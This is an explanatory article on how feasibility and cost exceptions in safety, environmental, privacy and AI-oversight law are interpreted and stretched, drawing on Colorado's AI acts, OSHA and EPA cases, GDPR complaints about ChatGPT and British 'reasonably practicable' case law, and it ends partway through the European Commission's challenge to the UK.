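# How feasibility exceptions in human oversight rules are interpreted and exploited

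## What a feasibility carve-out is

A feasibility carve-out is wording that limits a legal duty to what is feasible, practicable or reasonable, often in the same sentence that imposes the duty. Such carve-outs are common in environmental, health and safety law, in rules on disability access and in security standards for power grids. Legislators now also put them into laws that require people to supervise artificial intelligence.

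Colorado's AI act, *Senate Bill 24-205* (Colorado General Assembly, 2024), is a short example. It covered companies that use AI in consequential decisions about people, such as who gets a job or a home. People could appeal an adverse decision, and the appeal "must, if technically feasible, allow for human review". Colorado never implemented the act (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). The law that replaces it from January 2027 instead ties human review to what is "commercially reasonable".

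Suppose a lender covered by the 2024 wording runs a system that refuses applications faster than any employee could read them. The lender might argue that no person can keep up, so it owes only an automated appeal. A refused applicant might answer that an employee could still read one file the following week. The phrase "if technically feasible" doesn't settle which of them is right or, if thousands of people appeal, how many reviewers the lender must hire and whether it must slow the system down.

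### Duties, oversight and review

A feasibility carve-out leaves a legal duty in place but makes its extent depend on circumstances. A company excused this year may owe full compliance next year, once a suitable product is on sale. An exemption, by contrast, removes a party or an activity from the duty altogether.

Human oversight means the arrangements that let people understand, monitor, correct or stop an AI system. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) similarly defines it as the mechanisms through which people monitor, validate, intervene in or override what an automated system does. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) asks for the active involvement of at least one person who can intervene if necessary, in a definition that a Council of Europe document reproduces.

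Human review is narrower than oversight and means that a person examines one particular decision, before or after it takes effect. Colorado's replacement law, *Senate Bill 26-189* (Colorado General Assembly, 2026), defines it in unusual detail. The reviewer must be trained, have authority to approve, change or override the decision, and consider the available primary evidence without defaulting to the system's output. The reviewer also needs enough information to understand the main factors behind that output. A company can have oversight without review if an engineer watches error rates, ready to shut the system down, but never opens an applicant's file. It can also have review without oversight, since a clerk who handles appeals one at a time may never notice that the system refuses nearly everyone from one district.

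The timing of oversight matters as much as its scope, because speed affects some kinds of oversight more than others. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, describe approval before an action as a gate, because the system produces nothing until a person acts. They describe monitoring during operation as a switch, because the system runs by default and a person can stop or redirect it. On their account, a short window for vetoing an action is also a switch, even though it looks like approval, because the system goes ahead if the person does nothing.

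After a system has acted, someone who inspects its logs every week can change its future behaviour but not its past decisions, whereas an appeal reopens a single decision already in force. Baum and Laux also describe people setting limits before the system runs. In their example, a car's automatic emergency brake acts too quickly for a driver to correct it, but someone can adjust its sensitivity beforehand. They think such limits may still work for AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks in many steps), even when the agents act too quickly for people to monitor them live.

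A claim that oversight is infeasible therefore means little until the claimant names the kind of oversight. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls human approval of each action "impossible by construction" when an agent plans and acts across a long task. That seems too strong as a statement about engineering, since *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* notes that developers already design agents to ask their users for approval as they work. But a company cannot have a person approve every step and also keep the agent's speed. Whether such approval counts as infeasible depends largely on whether the law treats that speed as fixed.

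### Why legislators write carve-outs

The clearest reason for a feasibility carve-out is old equipment. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves security standards for the US power grid, and some of those standards apply only where compliance is technically feasible. In a 2010 order, FERC explained again that utilities have "long-life equipment" in place that does not fit easily with modern cybersecurity. Without the exception, a utility would have to immediately scrap working equipment or break the rule. This reason should weaken over time, since even long-lived equipment wears out.

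Regulated parties also differ in what they can afford. ILRU's *Public Accommodations* quotes the US rule on disability access in private businesses open to the public, which excuses a business from an "undue burden", meaning "significant difficulty or expense". The factors include the site's finances and number of employees, so the same wording can require more of a hotel chain than of a corner shop. Legislators can use a fixed threshold instead. Colorado's 2024 act exempted some companies with fewer than fifty employees from the duties to keep a risk management policy, assess impacts and publish a statement about their systems, but not from the duty to offer an appeal. A small company that found human review too expensive would have had to argue that "technically feasible" covers expense, which is not the natural reading.

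A flexible duty can also accommodate different levels of risk. A checklist from the European Data Protection Supervisor, EDPS (2026), recommends formal and fail-safe oversight where automated processing is likely to endanger people's rights, and accepts lighter arrangements for lower-risk uses.

A feasibility clause can also account for technology that does not exist yet. The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 directs the US government to protect workers from toxic substances "to the extent feasible", which allows the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) to tighten its limits as equipment improves, without a new statute. But officials then have to forecast what industry will be able to achieve. According to *OSHA's Feasibility Policy*, a 2016 note in the Harvard Law Review, the agency relies on burdensome site visits and surveys to learn what industry can do, and must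 set a limit while quite unsure what the lowest achievable one is. The note finds that these gaps in the evidence hinder OSHA from requiring much beyond common industry practice.

The same statute shows that legislators may also add a feasibility carve-out to avoid settling a disagreement. The original bill would have required standards under which no employee suffered "any impairment of health". Senator Peter Dominick feared that such language could "close every business" in the country, and Congress added "to the extent feasible". Congress did not settle whether the government was required, allowed or forbidden to weigh costs against benefits. The question reached the U.S. Supreme Court in *American Textile Manufacturers Institute v. Donovan* (1981), a dispute over cotton dust in textile mills. Justice William Rehnquist, dissenting, wrote that Congress had used the words "to mask a fundamental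 policy disagreement", and that had it been forced to choose, "there would have been no bill for the President to sign".

The majority disagreed. It thought Congress had deliberately placed workers' health above everything except the limits of what is achievable, and that a phrase open to several readings was not unusual. The majority's view prevailed as law, but Rehnquist's account of how such phrases get into statutes is hard to dismiss, because employers, unions and the government were still arguing over the meaning of one word eleven years after Congress passed the statute. Colorado's lawmakers worked on revising their AI act from the time it was signed. When the governor signed the replacement in May 2026, its sponsor Robert Rodriguez said of the earlier law, "It was pretty aggressive" (CBS News, *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*, 2026).

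### Four questions

Whoever drafts a carve-out has to answer four questions. If the drafter leaves any of them open, a regulator, a court or the regulated company itself will answer it.

1. Feasible against what baseline, and at what cost?
2. Who decides that compliance is infeasible?
3. Who must prove it?
4. What does the excused party owe instead?

The US rule on disability access for state and local governments, *§ 35.164 Duties* in the eCFR, settles all four in a single paragraph. It excuses a public body from any step that would fundamentally alter a service or impose "undue financial and administrative burdens". The 2024 Colorado clause is a useful contrast.

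| Question | Disability access rule | Colorado's 2024 clause |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline and cost | Cost counts, set against all resources available for the service | Only the word "technically" |
| Who decides | The head of the public body or a delegate, with written reasons | Nobody named; in practice the company, until the attorney general objects |
| Who must prove it | The public body | Nobody named |
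| What the party owes instead | Any other action that preserves the benefit as far as possible | The appeal itself, without a human reviewer |

The baseline is the equipment, design and date against which someone judges feasibility, and changing it can reverse the answer. In 2006, OSHA set its limit for hexavalent chromium, a metal compound that causes lung cancer, at 5 micrograms per cubic metre of air, after proposing 1. It found that ventilation, enclosures and changes in working practice could not achieve the lower figure in a substantial number of industries. Respirators would have helped, but OSHA excludes them when it assesses technological feasibility, even though it requires workers to wear them where other controls fall short. According to *OSHA's Feasibility Policy*, 3.5% of exposed workers would need respirators at the limit OSHA chose and 9.5% at the stricter one. OSHA estimated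 that the chosen limit would still leave 10 to 45 extra deaths per 1,000 workers over 45 years of exposure. There are decent reasons to prefer ventilation to masks, which are uncomfortable and make it harder to talk, but "infeasible" here meant infeasible with the equipment OSHA had decided to count. Similarly, if a software system has no means of pausing for a person, intervention is impossible in the system as built but may be quite easy in one that its developer could have built.

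People who object to a rule as infeasible tend to describe its burdens as impossibilities. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, presented the US Chamber of Commerce's objections to Colorado's draft rules for the replacement law. One draft rule would make companies name each source of the personal data behind a decision. Crenshaw called it "operationally infeasible" for companies with complex supply chains, and wrote that tracing every source may be "impossible without creating fraud, security, or trade-secret exposure". The objection may be a good one, but it concerns the burdens and risks of complying, so it might not qualify under a test of technical possibility.

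A feasibility carve-out can be "self-implementing", meaning that the regulated party applies the exception to itself without prior approval. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), the industry body that writes the power grid's security standards, proposed replacing "where technically feasible" with "per system capability". FERC (2026) objected that the new words would create "a self-implementing exceptions process with no reporting obligations". It was concerned that nobody outside a utility would know how often the utility had excused itself, so it directed NERC to write clear criteria for the exception and make reporting mandatory.

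When the evidence is poor, the burden of proof decides the case, and a company usually holds most of the evidence about its own internal systems. Colorado's 2024 act placed the burden on any company that relied on a listed exemption or claimed to have found and cured its own violation. Neither provision covers the human review clause, which is in a different section.

A company will press an infeasibility claim harder if nothing replaces the excused duty, because a successful claim then saves the whole cost of compliance. Requiring a compensating measure, meaning a substitute safeguard, reduces the saving. If the substitute costs nearly as much as the original, the company has little reason to exaggerate the difficulty of complying.

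### Proper use, stretching and abuse

Suppose a utility installed a controller long before a security rule existed, and the controller cannot run the protection the rule requires. The utility reports the gap, cuts the controller off from outside networks, and buys a compliant model when the old one wears out. This is a proper use of the exception because legislators had this kind of obstacle in mind, and the exception ends when the utility replaces the controller.

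Now suppose that compliant controllers are on sale, but the utility buys another of the old type and claims the exception again. Everything it tells the regulator is true, since the new unit cannot run the protection either, but the utility chose this obstacle. This is stretching, which means making a claim that fits the wording of the carve-out but no longer fits the reason for it. Abuse requires a false statement, such as reporting that the controller cannot run the protection when it can, or reporting a substitute safeguard that the utility never installed.

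Stretching is the hardest of these to police, because an inspector who checks only whether the claim is true will pass it. The useful evidence is when the obstacle arose, who created it, whether the company looked for alternatives, and whether it ever gave up the exception. A regulator can see little of that unless companies must keep records and hand them over.

A company can also evade a duty of human review without claiming infeasibility, by appointing a reviewer who does nothing. Under EU guidelines on automated decisions, which Spain's data protection authority quotes in AEPD's *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, a company cannot escape the rules "by fabricating human involvement". The guidelines give the example of a person who routinely applies machine-generated profiles with no actual influence on the result. A company short of reviewers can therefore either claim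 the exception or fake the review, and a regulator that tightens the exception should expect more companies to try faking reviews.

Outsiders can't easily tell whether a human review is a deliberate sham. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* observes that when people must approve every decision, they start rubber-stamping as volume rises, so a reviewer who always agrees with the machine may be there for show, may be honest but overloaded, or may be working with a system that is usually right. Among other remedies, the paper suggests auditing a sample of the agreements as well as the objections.

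## What counts as technically feasible

Hospitals sterilise instruments with ethylene oxide, a gas suspected of causing cancer. In 1984 OSHA cut the limit on workers' average exposure from 50 parts per million of air (ppm) to 1. *Gauging Control Technology and Regulatory Impacts in Occupational Safety and Health* (1995), a study by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, examined how hospitals responded. Its findings show how the choice of baseline can change whether the same machine counts as technically feasible.

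When a hospital's steriliser lets out more gas than the new limit allows, whether compliance is feasible depends on the baseline. It is infeasible with the equipment the hospital already has but feasible with the best equipment on sale, because in 1984 hospitals could buy exhaust devices to fit to their old sterilisers. The vast majority complied within a year and a half.

What counts as feasible also depends on the deadline. The federal institute that researches workplace safety had recommended a limit of 0.1 ppm. OSHA found that infeasible because no instrument could reliably measure so little gas, which was true in 1984. By 1986 or 1987, scientists at the institute and elsewhere had demonstrated instruments that could. If OSHA had considered what instruments could exist a few years later, it would have lost its main reason for stopping at 1 ppm. The Office of Technology Assessment found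 little evidence that anyone had looked ahead.

Firms usually want a regulator to judge them by the equipment they already have. NERC's proposed wording for the power grid, "per system capability", comes close to that baseline. Such a baseline is easy to check, but it rewards firms for putting off replacements. Judging firms by the equipment on sale removes that reward, but the regulator must then decide which firms the equipment suits. Resources' *Environmental Rule Making in Action* notes that devices designed for large modern plants may be inappropriate for older or smaller ones. If the baseline is what industry could build by a deadline, someone has to forecast that and defend the forecast.

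### Sound engineering

In 1969 the US Secretary of Transportation gave final approval to a six-lane motorway through Overton Park, a 342-acre city park in Memphis. Federal law allowed him to fund a road through a public park only if there was no "feasible and prudent" alternative. Local residents and conservation groups sued, arguing that the road could go round the park to the north or south, or through a tunnel beneath it.

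In *Citizens To Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971), Marshall wrote for the Supreme Court that the Secretary of Transportation could rely on the word "feasible" only if he found that "as a matter of sound engineering" nobody could build the highway along any other route. The government had conceded that the word left him little discretion, and the parties hardly argued about this reading. The trial court still treated it as settled law when the case came back (*Citizens to Preserve Overton Park, Inc. v. Volpe*, W.D. Tenn. 1972).

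Very little is infeasible on this reading. Engineers can build a road almost anywhere if someone will pay for it, so the government relied on the word "prudent" instead, arguing that it let the Secretary weigh the loss of parkland against cost, safety and other factors. Marshall rejected this open-ended balancing. The public already owns its parks and nobody lives in them, so a park will nearly always be the cheapest and least disruptive place for a road. If Congress had wanted cost and disruption to count as much as preserving parkland, it would not have needed the statute. Cost or disruption could justify using the park only if it reached "extraordinary magnitudes".

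Congress had used two adjectives, so the Court could exclude cost from the meaning of the first. Most exceptions have only one adjective, and courts have had to decide separately whether its meaning includes cost. Colorado's 2024 phrase, "technically feasible", seems closer to the engineering test, under which a lender with a long queue of appeals would still have to provide human review.

### What a typical firm could do by the deadline

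The engineering test works less well for a rule that covers thousands of workplaces, since a control that works in one may fail in another. OSHA faced this problem in 1978, when it cut the limit on lead in workplace air from 200 micrograms per cubic metre to 50. As with the later chromium limit, respirators did not count towards the new figure, so employers had to reach it through engineering controls and working practices. Industry and unions both challenged the rule.

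*United Steelworkers of America v. Marshall* (1980) is the leading decision on what OSHA has to show about feasibility. Chief Judge J. Skelly Wright of the federal appeals court in Washington noticed a circularity in OSHA's earlier rules, which had required engineering controls only where they were feasible. He asked how such a rule could ever be infeasible if employers had to do only what was feasible. He resolved the problem by testing feasibility at two different times.

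A court first tests the rule before anyone enforces it. OSHA must show a reasonable possibility that "the typical firm" will be able to develop and install controls that meet the limit "in most of its operations". It can rely on technology already in use, or on technology someone has conceived if industry can reasonably refine and distribute it before the deadline. OSHA doesn't have to find a plant that already meets the limit or identify the single device that will work. It must separately show that the cost is unlikely to threaten the industry's existence or competitive structure.

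If OSHA shows that a rule is technically feasible, the law presumes that firms can comply. The rule stands even if workers in a few operations will still need respirators, but firms must install whatever controls will help in those operations.

The second test comes later, when a particular employer says it cannot comply. The employer can ask for a temporary variance, generally for a year and at most for about three. If OSHA cites the employer, it can try to prove that the controls don't work in a particular operation, or even that the whole industry cannot meet the limit. An employer that wins may use respirators instead.

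Judging feasibility by the typical firm is demanding for laggards, because one company's old plant is weak evidence of what its industry can do. It is also lenient on the regulator. Wright accepted that a rule could pass the first test and later prove impossible, and he thought the later forms of relief made that risk tolerable. But OSHA still needed evidence. The court found that OSHA had not adequately supported the feasibility of the lead rule for certain industries and sent those parts back, as OSHA (1981) acknowledged.

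Leaving a feasibility exception out of a rule does not seem to remove it reliably. OSHA had omitted "feasible" from the paragraph on engineering controls, partly to stop individual employers from pleading infeasibility when inspectors cited them. The lead industry argued that the omission made the rule absolute, and that OSHA had to prove it feasible for every workplace. Wright disagreed, concluding from other passages in OSHA's explanation and from its lawyer's assurances in court that employers could still raise the defence. OSHA's *Occupational Exposure to Lead* (1981) then amended the paragraph to match the decision.

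### Rules that force technology

A technology-forcing rule requires performance that existing technology does not deliver. Its supporters argue that companies have little reason to invent a safeguard if the lack of one excuses them from compliance. Car pollution gave them a good example. US law in the 1960s tied emission limits to what was already technologically feasible, and progress was slow. In 1967 the responsible cabinet secretary told Congress that the technology had meandered until regulation "took it by the hand and gave it a good pull". Two years later the Justice Department sued the four largest carmakers for conspiring to delay pollution controls, and they settled.

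In 1970, Congress changed its approach and required 1975 cars to emit at least 90% less carbon monoxide and unburned hydrocarbons than the 1970 limits allowed. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) set the new limits at 3.4 grams of carbon monoxide and 0.41 grams of hydrocarbons per mile. Manufacturers could apply for one extra year if, among other conditions, they had made all good faith efforts and could show that effective technology was not available. Five companies applied in 1972, and EPA administrator William Ruckelshaus refused them all.

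Leventhal (1973), in *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus*, reviewed the refusal for the same appeals court that later decided the lead case. The companies and their suppliers had tested about 500 vehicles. Only one had met the limits, and none had done so over 50,000 miles, the distance for which the law required a car to stay clean. The EPA had nevertheless predicted that the three biggest companies could comply, by adjusting their test results and then applying a formula:

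emissions at 50,000 miles = emissions at 4,000 miles × deterioration factor

The result depended almost entirely on the last term. For Ford's cars the EPA used an average factor of 0.80 for hydrocarbons, which means that the cars would become cleaner with age. The National Academy of Sciences, which Congress had asked to study the question independently, used 2.5. A car that emits 0.30 grams of hydrocarbons per mile at 4,000 miles would emit 0.24 grams at 50,000 miles under the EPA's factor and pass, but 0.75 grams under the academy's and fail badly. The EPA never explained why it expected no deterioration. Its prediction for General Motors was even weaker, because it took the emissions of a car without a catalytic converter and assumed that a converter would work as well on that car as on Ford's.

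The companies argued that technology was "available" only if it existed when they applied. Leventhal rejected this because engineers could keep improving a design during the roughly two years before production. The EPA could therefore judge feasibility by what the companies would be able to build in time, but it could not use a "crystal ball". If test results conflicted with its prediction, it had to show that its method of prediction was reliable.

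He also compared the consequences of the two possible mistakes. If the EPA granted an extra year that the companies did not need, the academy expected little extra pollution, because 1974 cars were already much cleaner than uncontrolled ones. If the EPA refused and the companies then missed the limits, nobody would really shut down an industry that supported about one in seven American jobs. The EPA would have to relax the limits late, after Ford, apparently the leader in pollution control, had prepared to meet them. Ford's cars might then drive worse than its rivals' because they were built to meet limits that no longer applied. The court sent the case back to the EPA but didn't order it to grant the extra year.

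This reasoning is persuasive for a one-year delay, but it would be much weaker for an exception with no end date, because Leventhal relied on the firm limit due in 1976.

The EPA considered technology available if it could satisfy "basic demand" for new cars, even with fewer models and engine types to choose from. Leventhal was inclined to agree, and had no sympathy for "the driving preferences of hot rodders". But he refused to let the EPA force light trucks off the market, because they needed powerful engines to haul heavy loads and he concluded that Congress had meant the strict limits for passenger cars. A company therefore could not plead infeasibility just because compliance would cause some loss of performance and variety. Companies make a similar argument when they say that human oversight would make an AI system too slow.

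Three years later the Supreme Court considered a law that left even less room for claims of infeasibility. Under the Clean Air Act, each state writes a plan to meet national air quality standards, and the EPA approves or rejects it. Union Electric, a power company, said it could not meet Missouri's limits on sulphur dioxide. Courts had disagreed about whether the EPA could consider such a claim. In *St. Joe Minerals Corp. v. EPA* (1975), the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, had held that the EPA could reject parts of a plan as infeasible, while admitting that the statute did not expressly say so.

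In *Union Electric v. EPA* (1976), Marshall wrote for a unanimous Court that the EPA could not reject a state's air pollution plan for being infeasible. *Other End-of-Term Supreme Court Decisions*, a summary in the Environmental Law Reporter, explains that Congress had meant to force polluters to develop devices that might at first look infeasible. The Court added that the Clean Air Act gave companies ample opportunity to seek relief for infeasibility elsewhere, most importantly from the state as it wrote the plan. Justice Lewis Powell agreed with the result but doubted that Congress would have accepted a power company closing because it could not comply.

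### What happened to the claims

The carmakers' claim was partly right. In the EPA's *Decision of the Administrator* (1973), Ruckelshaus this time granted the extra year and set looser interim limits. The industry then met the interim limits for 1975 and 1976 with the catalytic converter. People often cite the converter as proof that industry exaggerates, and it did arrive on time, but the original limits took effect late. In June 1975, President Gerald Ford wanted Congress to keep the existing limits until 1981, according to the White House's *Press Conference of Frank Zarb* (1975). Congress eventually postponed the original 1975 limit for hydrocarbons to 1980 models and the one for carbon monoxide to 1981 models.

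Forcing a technology can also create a new hazard. According to the White House (1975), EPA hearings established that converters produced sulphuric acid in amounts that could pose a significant risk to public health.

Vinyl chloride is a better case for the sceptics. Factories turn this gas into PVC plastic, and in 1974 OSHA cut the exposure limit from 500 ppm to 1 ppm. Industry representatives said they could not comply, and OSHA's own consultant agreed. Nobody had good evidence from a working plant that 1 ppm was achievable. OSHA adopted the limit anyway and allowed up to seven years for engineering controls. The industry complied in about 18 months, mostly through routine work such as fixing leaks and improving ventilation. Within a year, one firm had also begun selling a new process that made PVC more efficiently and exposed workers to less of the gas.

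The Office of Technology Assessment compared predictions with outcomes for eight OSHA rules. These are the five that limited exposure to a substance, with results for the industry the office examined in each case.

| Rule and industry | Change in limit | Predicted cost | Actual cost | Did the industry meet it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vinyl chloride, 1974: chemical plants | 500 to 1 ppm | About $1 billion in total | $228–278 million in total | Yes, in about 18 months |
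| Cotton dust, 1978: textile mills | 1,000 to 200 micrograms per cubic metre in yarn making | $280 million a year | $83 million a year | Yes |
| Lead, 1978: smelters of scrap lead | 200 to 50 micrograms per cubic metre | $150 million in capital | At most $20 million in capital | No, as of 1994 |
| Ethylene oxide, 1984: hospitals | 50 to 1 ppm | $24 million a year | Somewhat more | Yes |
| Formaldehyde, 1987: metal foundries | 3 to 1 ppm | $11 million a year | About $6 million a year | Yes |

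Industry had called compliance unworkable in six of the eight cases, but it was right only about the lead smelters. OSHA had judged technical feasibility correctly in seven of the eight.

The forecasts were wrong largely because analysts tended to assume that a factory would keep its existing process and add fans and enclosures. Textile mills instead replaced old machinery, which they needed to do anyway because of foreign competition, and the new machines made less dust. Most foundries switched to resins that contained less formaldehyde. These alternatives were known at the time, but OSHA based its estimates on conventional controls because they were easier to defend in court.

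The important exception is the smelters that recover lead from scrap, mainly old batteries. Wright's court had upheld the rule as feasible for them, but by 1994 most still exceeded even the old limit of 200 micrograms. OSHA had counted on a new type of furnace, but the only American smelter of scrap lead that used it went bankrupt in the mid-1980s. The price of lead had collapsed, and the smelters were also paying to comply with new EPA rules. The smelters relied mostly on respirators and better hygiene. Lead levels in workers' blood still fell markedly, partly because there was less lead in the environment generally.

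However, the limit may have been technically feasible. OSHA enforced it leniently, and the smelters spent far less on engineering controls than OSHA had expected. The Office of Technology Assessment rated the feasibility finding "unclear", which seems fair, because OSHA tolerated non-compliance for fifteen years and so never learned whether the smelters could have complied.

Some of the regulator's own claims of infeasibility proved right. In the cotton dust case, OSHA rejected some participants' proposal for a limit of 100 micrograms in yarn making because only some plants had reached it, and only in some operations. Research several years later found no new technology that would have made that limit widely achievable. OSHA's claim that a limit of 0.1 ppm for ethylene oxide was infeasible also proved right, but only for two or three years.

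In another case the obstacle was certification. In 1988 OSHA allowed metal-stamping presses to start automatically when a sensor detected that the operator was clear, provided that an independent organisation certified the safety system. Engineers could meet every technical requirement of the rule, and the technology already worked in Europe. But OSHA had not found out whether any organisation would certify it, and none in the United States offered to, apparently because the fees looked too small for the risk of lawsuits. By 1994 almost no American factory had adopted the technology.

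Eight rules are a small sample, and the Office of Technology Assessment warned against treating them as representative. It had included a large share of costly and controversial rules, where it expected objections to be strongest, and it thought this made the findings more telling. But OSHA had already dropped the limits it thought it could not defend, so the study mostly tested objections to rules OSHA thought it could defend, which biases the findings in the other direction. The record gives a regulator good reason to doubt an industry's claim that it cannot comply, especially if the industry has considered only additions to its present process, but it doesn't show that such claims are usually false.

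### Impossibility in European privacy law

Article 20 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people obtain the data they have given a company in a form they can reuse. Under Article 20(2), they can also have the company send the data directly to another company "where technically feasible". According to the regulation's preamble, companies need not adopt or maintain compatible systems for this purpose, so feasibility depends on the systems both companies already have. This is generous to companies, but the person loses little because the company must still give them a copy. Under guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities, a company that cannot make the transfer should explain why.

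The right to have false data corrected, in Article 16 of the GDPR, has no feasibility exception. This became important with large language models, which generate text from statistical patterns in their training data and can state false things about real people. In April 2024 noyb, an Austrian privacy group, filed a complaint against OpenAI with Austria's data protection authority because ChatGPT had given a wrong date of birth for a public figure. According to noyb, OpenAI said it could not correct the date, and could block it only by also blocking other information about the person.

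A month later a taskforce of the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, published preliminary views on ChatGPT. It said that companies cannot invoke technical impossibility to justify breaking the GDPR's requirements, because the GDPR obliges them to plan for data protection when they decide how to process data, as well as when they process it. This moves the baseline back to the design stage. By the taskforce's reasoning, a company should have thought about correction before it built the model, even if OpenAI is right that nobody can change one date in the finished model. The taskforce also observed that OpenAI steered people towards erasure where correction was not feasible, and said that warning users about errors did not satisfy the duty of accuracy.

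Data protection authorities differ on whether a language model stores personal data. In July 2024 Hamburg's authority argued in a discussion paper that it does not, so people can demand correction of a system's inputs and outputs but not of the model itself. On that view a company has much less to correct and little reason to plead that correction is impossible. The European Data Protection Board was more cautious in December 2024. It said that authorities must decide case by case whether a model trained on personal data is anonymous, and that a company must show that the likelihood of extracting such data is insignificant.

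In March 2025 noyb filed a second complaint, in Norway, for a man whom ChatGPT had falsely described as the murderer of two of his children. The invented story included correct details about his family and home town. By then OpenAI had connected ChatGPT to web search, and ChatGPT no longer repeated the accusation, but noyb argued that the false data might remain inside the model. It asked the Norwegian authority to order OpenAI to delete the output and to fine-tune the model, which means training it further on selected examples. Fine-tuning is an established technique, so the question is whether it can stop the model from repeating the falsehood without damaging its other answers, which is narrower than whether anyone can edit a fact inside a model.

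## When cost excuses a safeguard

Very little is infeasible under the engineering test from the Overton Park case, so arguments about feasibility usually become arguments about money. Whether expense excuses omitting a safeguard depends largely on the rule's wording.

### How much cost each phrase admits

The table runs from the strictest phrase to the most lenient. The two in the middle have the meanings that British courts gave them.

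| Phrase | How cost counts |
|---|---|
| "Possible" | Not at all |
| "Practicable" | Hardly at all; the duty covers whatever known methods can achieve |
| "Reasonably practicable" | Cost is an excuse only if it is grossly disproportionate to the risk |
| "Commercially reasonable" | Cost and profit count from the start |

Colorado's new AI law uses the phrase "commercially reasonable", which comes from American commercial law. Courts applying it tend to ask what a sensible business would do in the same position, a test with no built-in preference for safety.

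These meanings do not carry over from one legal system to another. The US Clean Water Act requires factories to use the "best practicable" pollution controls, and the EPA must consider their total cost in relation to their benefits. An American factory could therefore benefit from an argument about cost, even though the word "practicable" gave a British factory almost no room for one.

The strict British reading of "practicable" comes from *Adsett v K and L Steelfounders* (1953). A foundry worker had developed lung disease from dust, and the law required his employer to take "all practicable measures" against it. The employer eventually installed a dust extractor, and the worker argued that it should have done so sooner. The Court of Appeal accepted that "practicable" was stricter than "reasonably practicable", so the employer could not simply weigh the expense against the risk. But the employer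 still won, because the industry had not known of that method while the worker was exposed. Even a test that leaves out cost therefore needs a baseline, here the state of knowledge at the time.

### Gross disproportion

In 1947 a rock fall killed a miner in a South Wales colliery, and his widow sued the National Coal Board. The Coal Mines Act 1911 required mine owners to secure the roof and sides of every tunnel miners travelled along. An owner could escape liability only by proving that securing them was not "reasonably practicable" (CASCAIDr, *Edwards v National Coal Board*, 2017).

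The Court of Appeal decided the case in 1949. Lord Justice Asquith called "reasonably practicable" a narrower term than "physically possible", in a passage that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, still quotes. He said the owner had to weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it. The owner had a defence only if there was "a gross disproportion between them", with the risk insignificant beside the sacrifice. The court added that the greater the risk, the less weight cost should have. The Board lost because it had not shown such a disproportion.

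Five years later the House of Lords considered another fatal rock fall, in *Marshall v Gotham* (1954), and the mine owner won. A rare geological fault in a gypsum mine had brought down a roof that had seemed sound when the company tested it. Props might have helped, but they would have been expensive and the protection far from complete. Lord Reid warned that courts should not lightly find a practicable precaution unreasonable when lives were at stake, but he thought propping the roof was unreasonable here because the danger was so rare.

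Some British safety professionals doubt that the word "grossly" still applies after this second case. *Edwards vs National Coal Board 1949*, a discussion on a forum for the profession, points out that the Lords decided the case without using that word. SHP, a magazine for safety professionals, notes that HSE relies on a compensation claim, not a prosecution, and that the claim predates the 1974 act that HSE enforces. HSE still uses gross disproportion.

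The test can be written as a formula. A measure is required unless:

cost > k × risk removed × value placed on it

For fatal accidents, the risk removed is the number of deaths the measure is expected to prevent, and the value is an amount of money per death. The factor k sets how many times larger than the benefit the cost must be before it excuses leaving the measure out. If k is 1, the test is an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits. UKOPA's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004), a draft summary of HSE's views circulated by Britain's pipeline operators, gives the same test as a ratio of costs to benefits and puts k at "upwards of 1", depending partly on the size of the risk.

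HSE has no algorithm for deciding when disproportion becomes gross and tells its inspectors to judge each case, but it does have rules of thumb. Its nuclear inspectors start from figures that HSE gave to a public inquiry into the Sizewell B power station in 1987: a k of up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high risks to the public. Its division for major industrial hazards uses similar figures. None of these figures comes from a court ruling, and a version of the guidance held by UKOPA (2025) says the courts have given no authoritative guidance on which factors make a cost grossly disproportionate.

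Suppose 20 workers each face a 1 in 10,000 risk of death every year, and a safeguard would remove that risk for 10 years. The expected number of deaths prevented is 20 × 1/10,000 × 10, or 0.02. If preventing a death is valued at £2 million, the benefit is £40,000, and an ordinary cost-benefit test would excuse an employer from spending more. With k = 3, the employer must spend up to three times that, or £120,000.

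The £2 million is a round figure for illustration. HSE's *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'* sets out the official amounts, most recently for 2024/25, and recommends checking how much the result would change if those amounts were wrong. Here, a value 10% higher would raise the limit by 10%, to £132,000.

Errors in the risk estimate can matter much more, and the employer usually makes that estimate. If the employer puts the yearly risk at 1 in 100,000 when it is really 1 in 10,000, the limit falls from £120,000 to £12,000, and a k of 3 is too small to make up for the tenfold error.

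How a company counts savings can also decide whether it must install a safeguard. Suppose the safeguard costs £150,000 but would save the company £20,000 in damage to its plant. Under HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, the company subtracts that saving from the cost, which leaves £130,000, just over the £120,000 limit. But HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* suggests that if the plant itself serves a safety purpose, such as treating hazardous waste, the company might need to count the saving as a benefit instead. That would raise the benefits from £40,000 to £60,000 and the limit, at three times the benefits, to £180,000. The £150,000 cost would then fall within the limit, and the company would have to install the safeguard. The checklist acknowledges that this method can bias the result in favour of safety.

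### The Commission's challenge

A 1989 EU directive obliges employers to ensure the safety and health of workers in every aspect related to their work. Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires this only "so far as is reasonably practicable", a qualification absent from the directive. The European Commission thought the British wording was too lenient on employers, and in March 2005 it took the United Kingdom to the European Court of Justice in *Commission v United Kingdom* (case C-127/05).

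According to Agence Europe's *Court accepts "reasonably practicable" qualification in British legislation on health and safety* (2007), the Commission claimed that British law gave employers an "escape clause". The directive has its own narrow exception for unforeseeable circumstances and exceptional events. The Commission argued that employers were responsible for any other harm, and that Britain therefore could not add a second exception based on cost.

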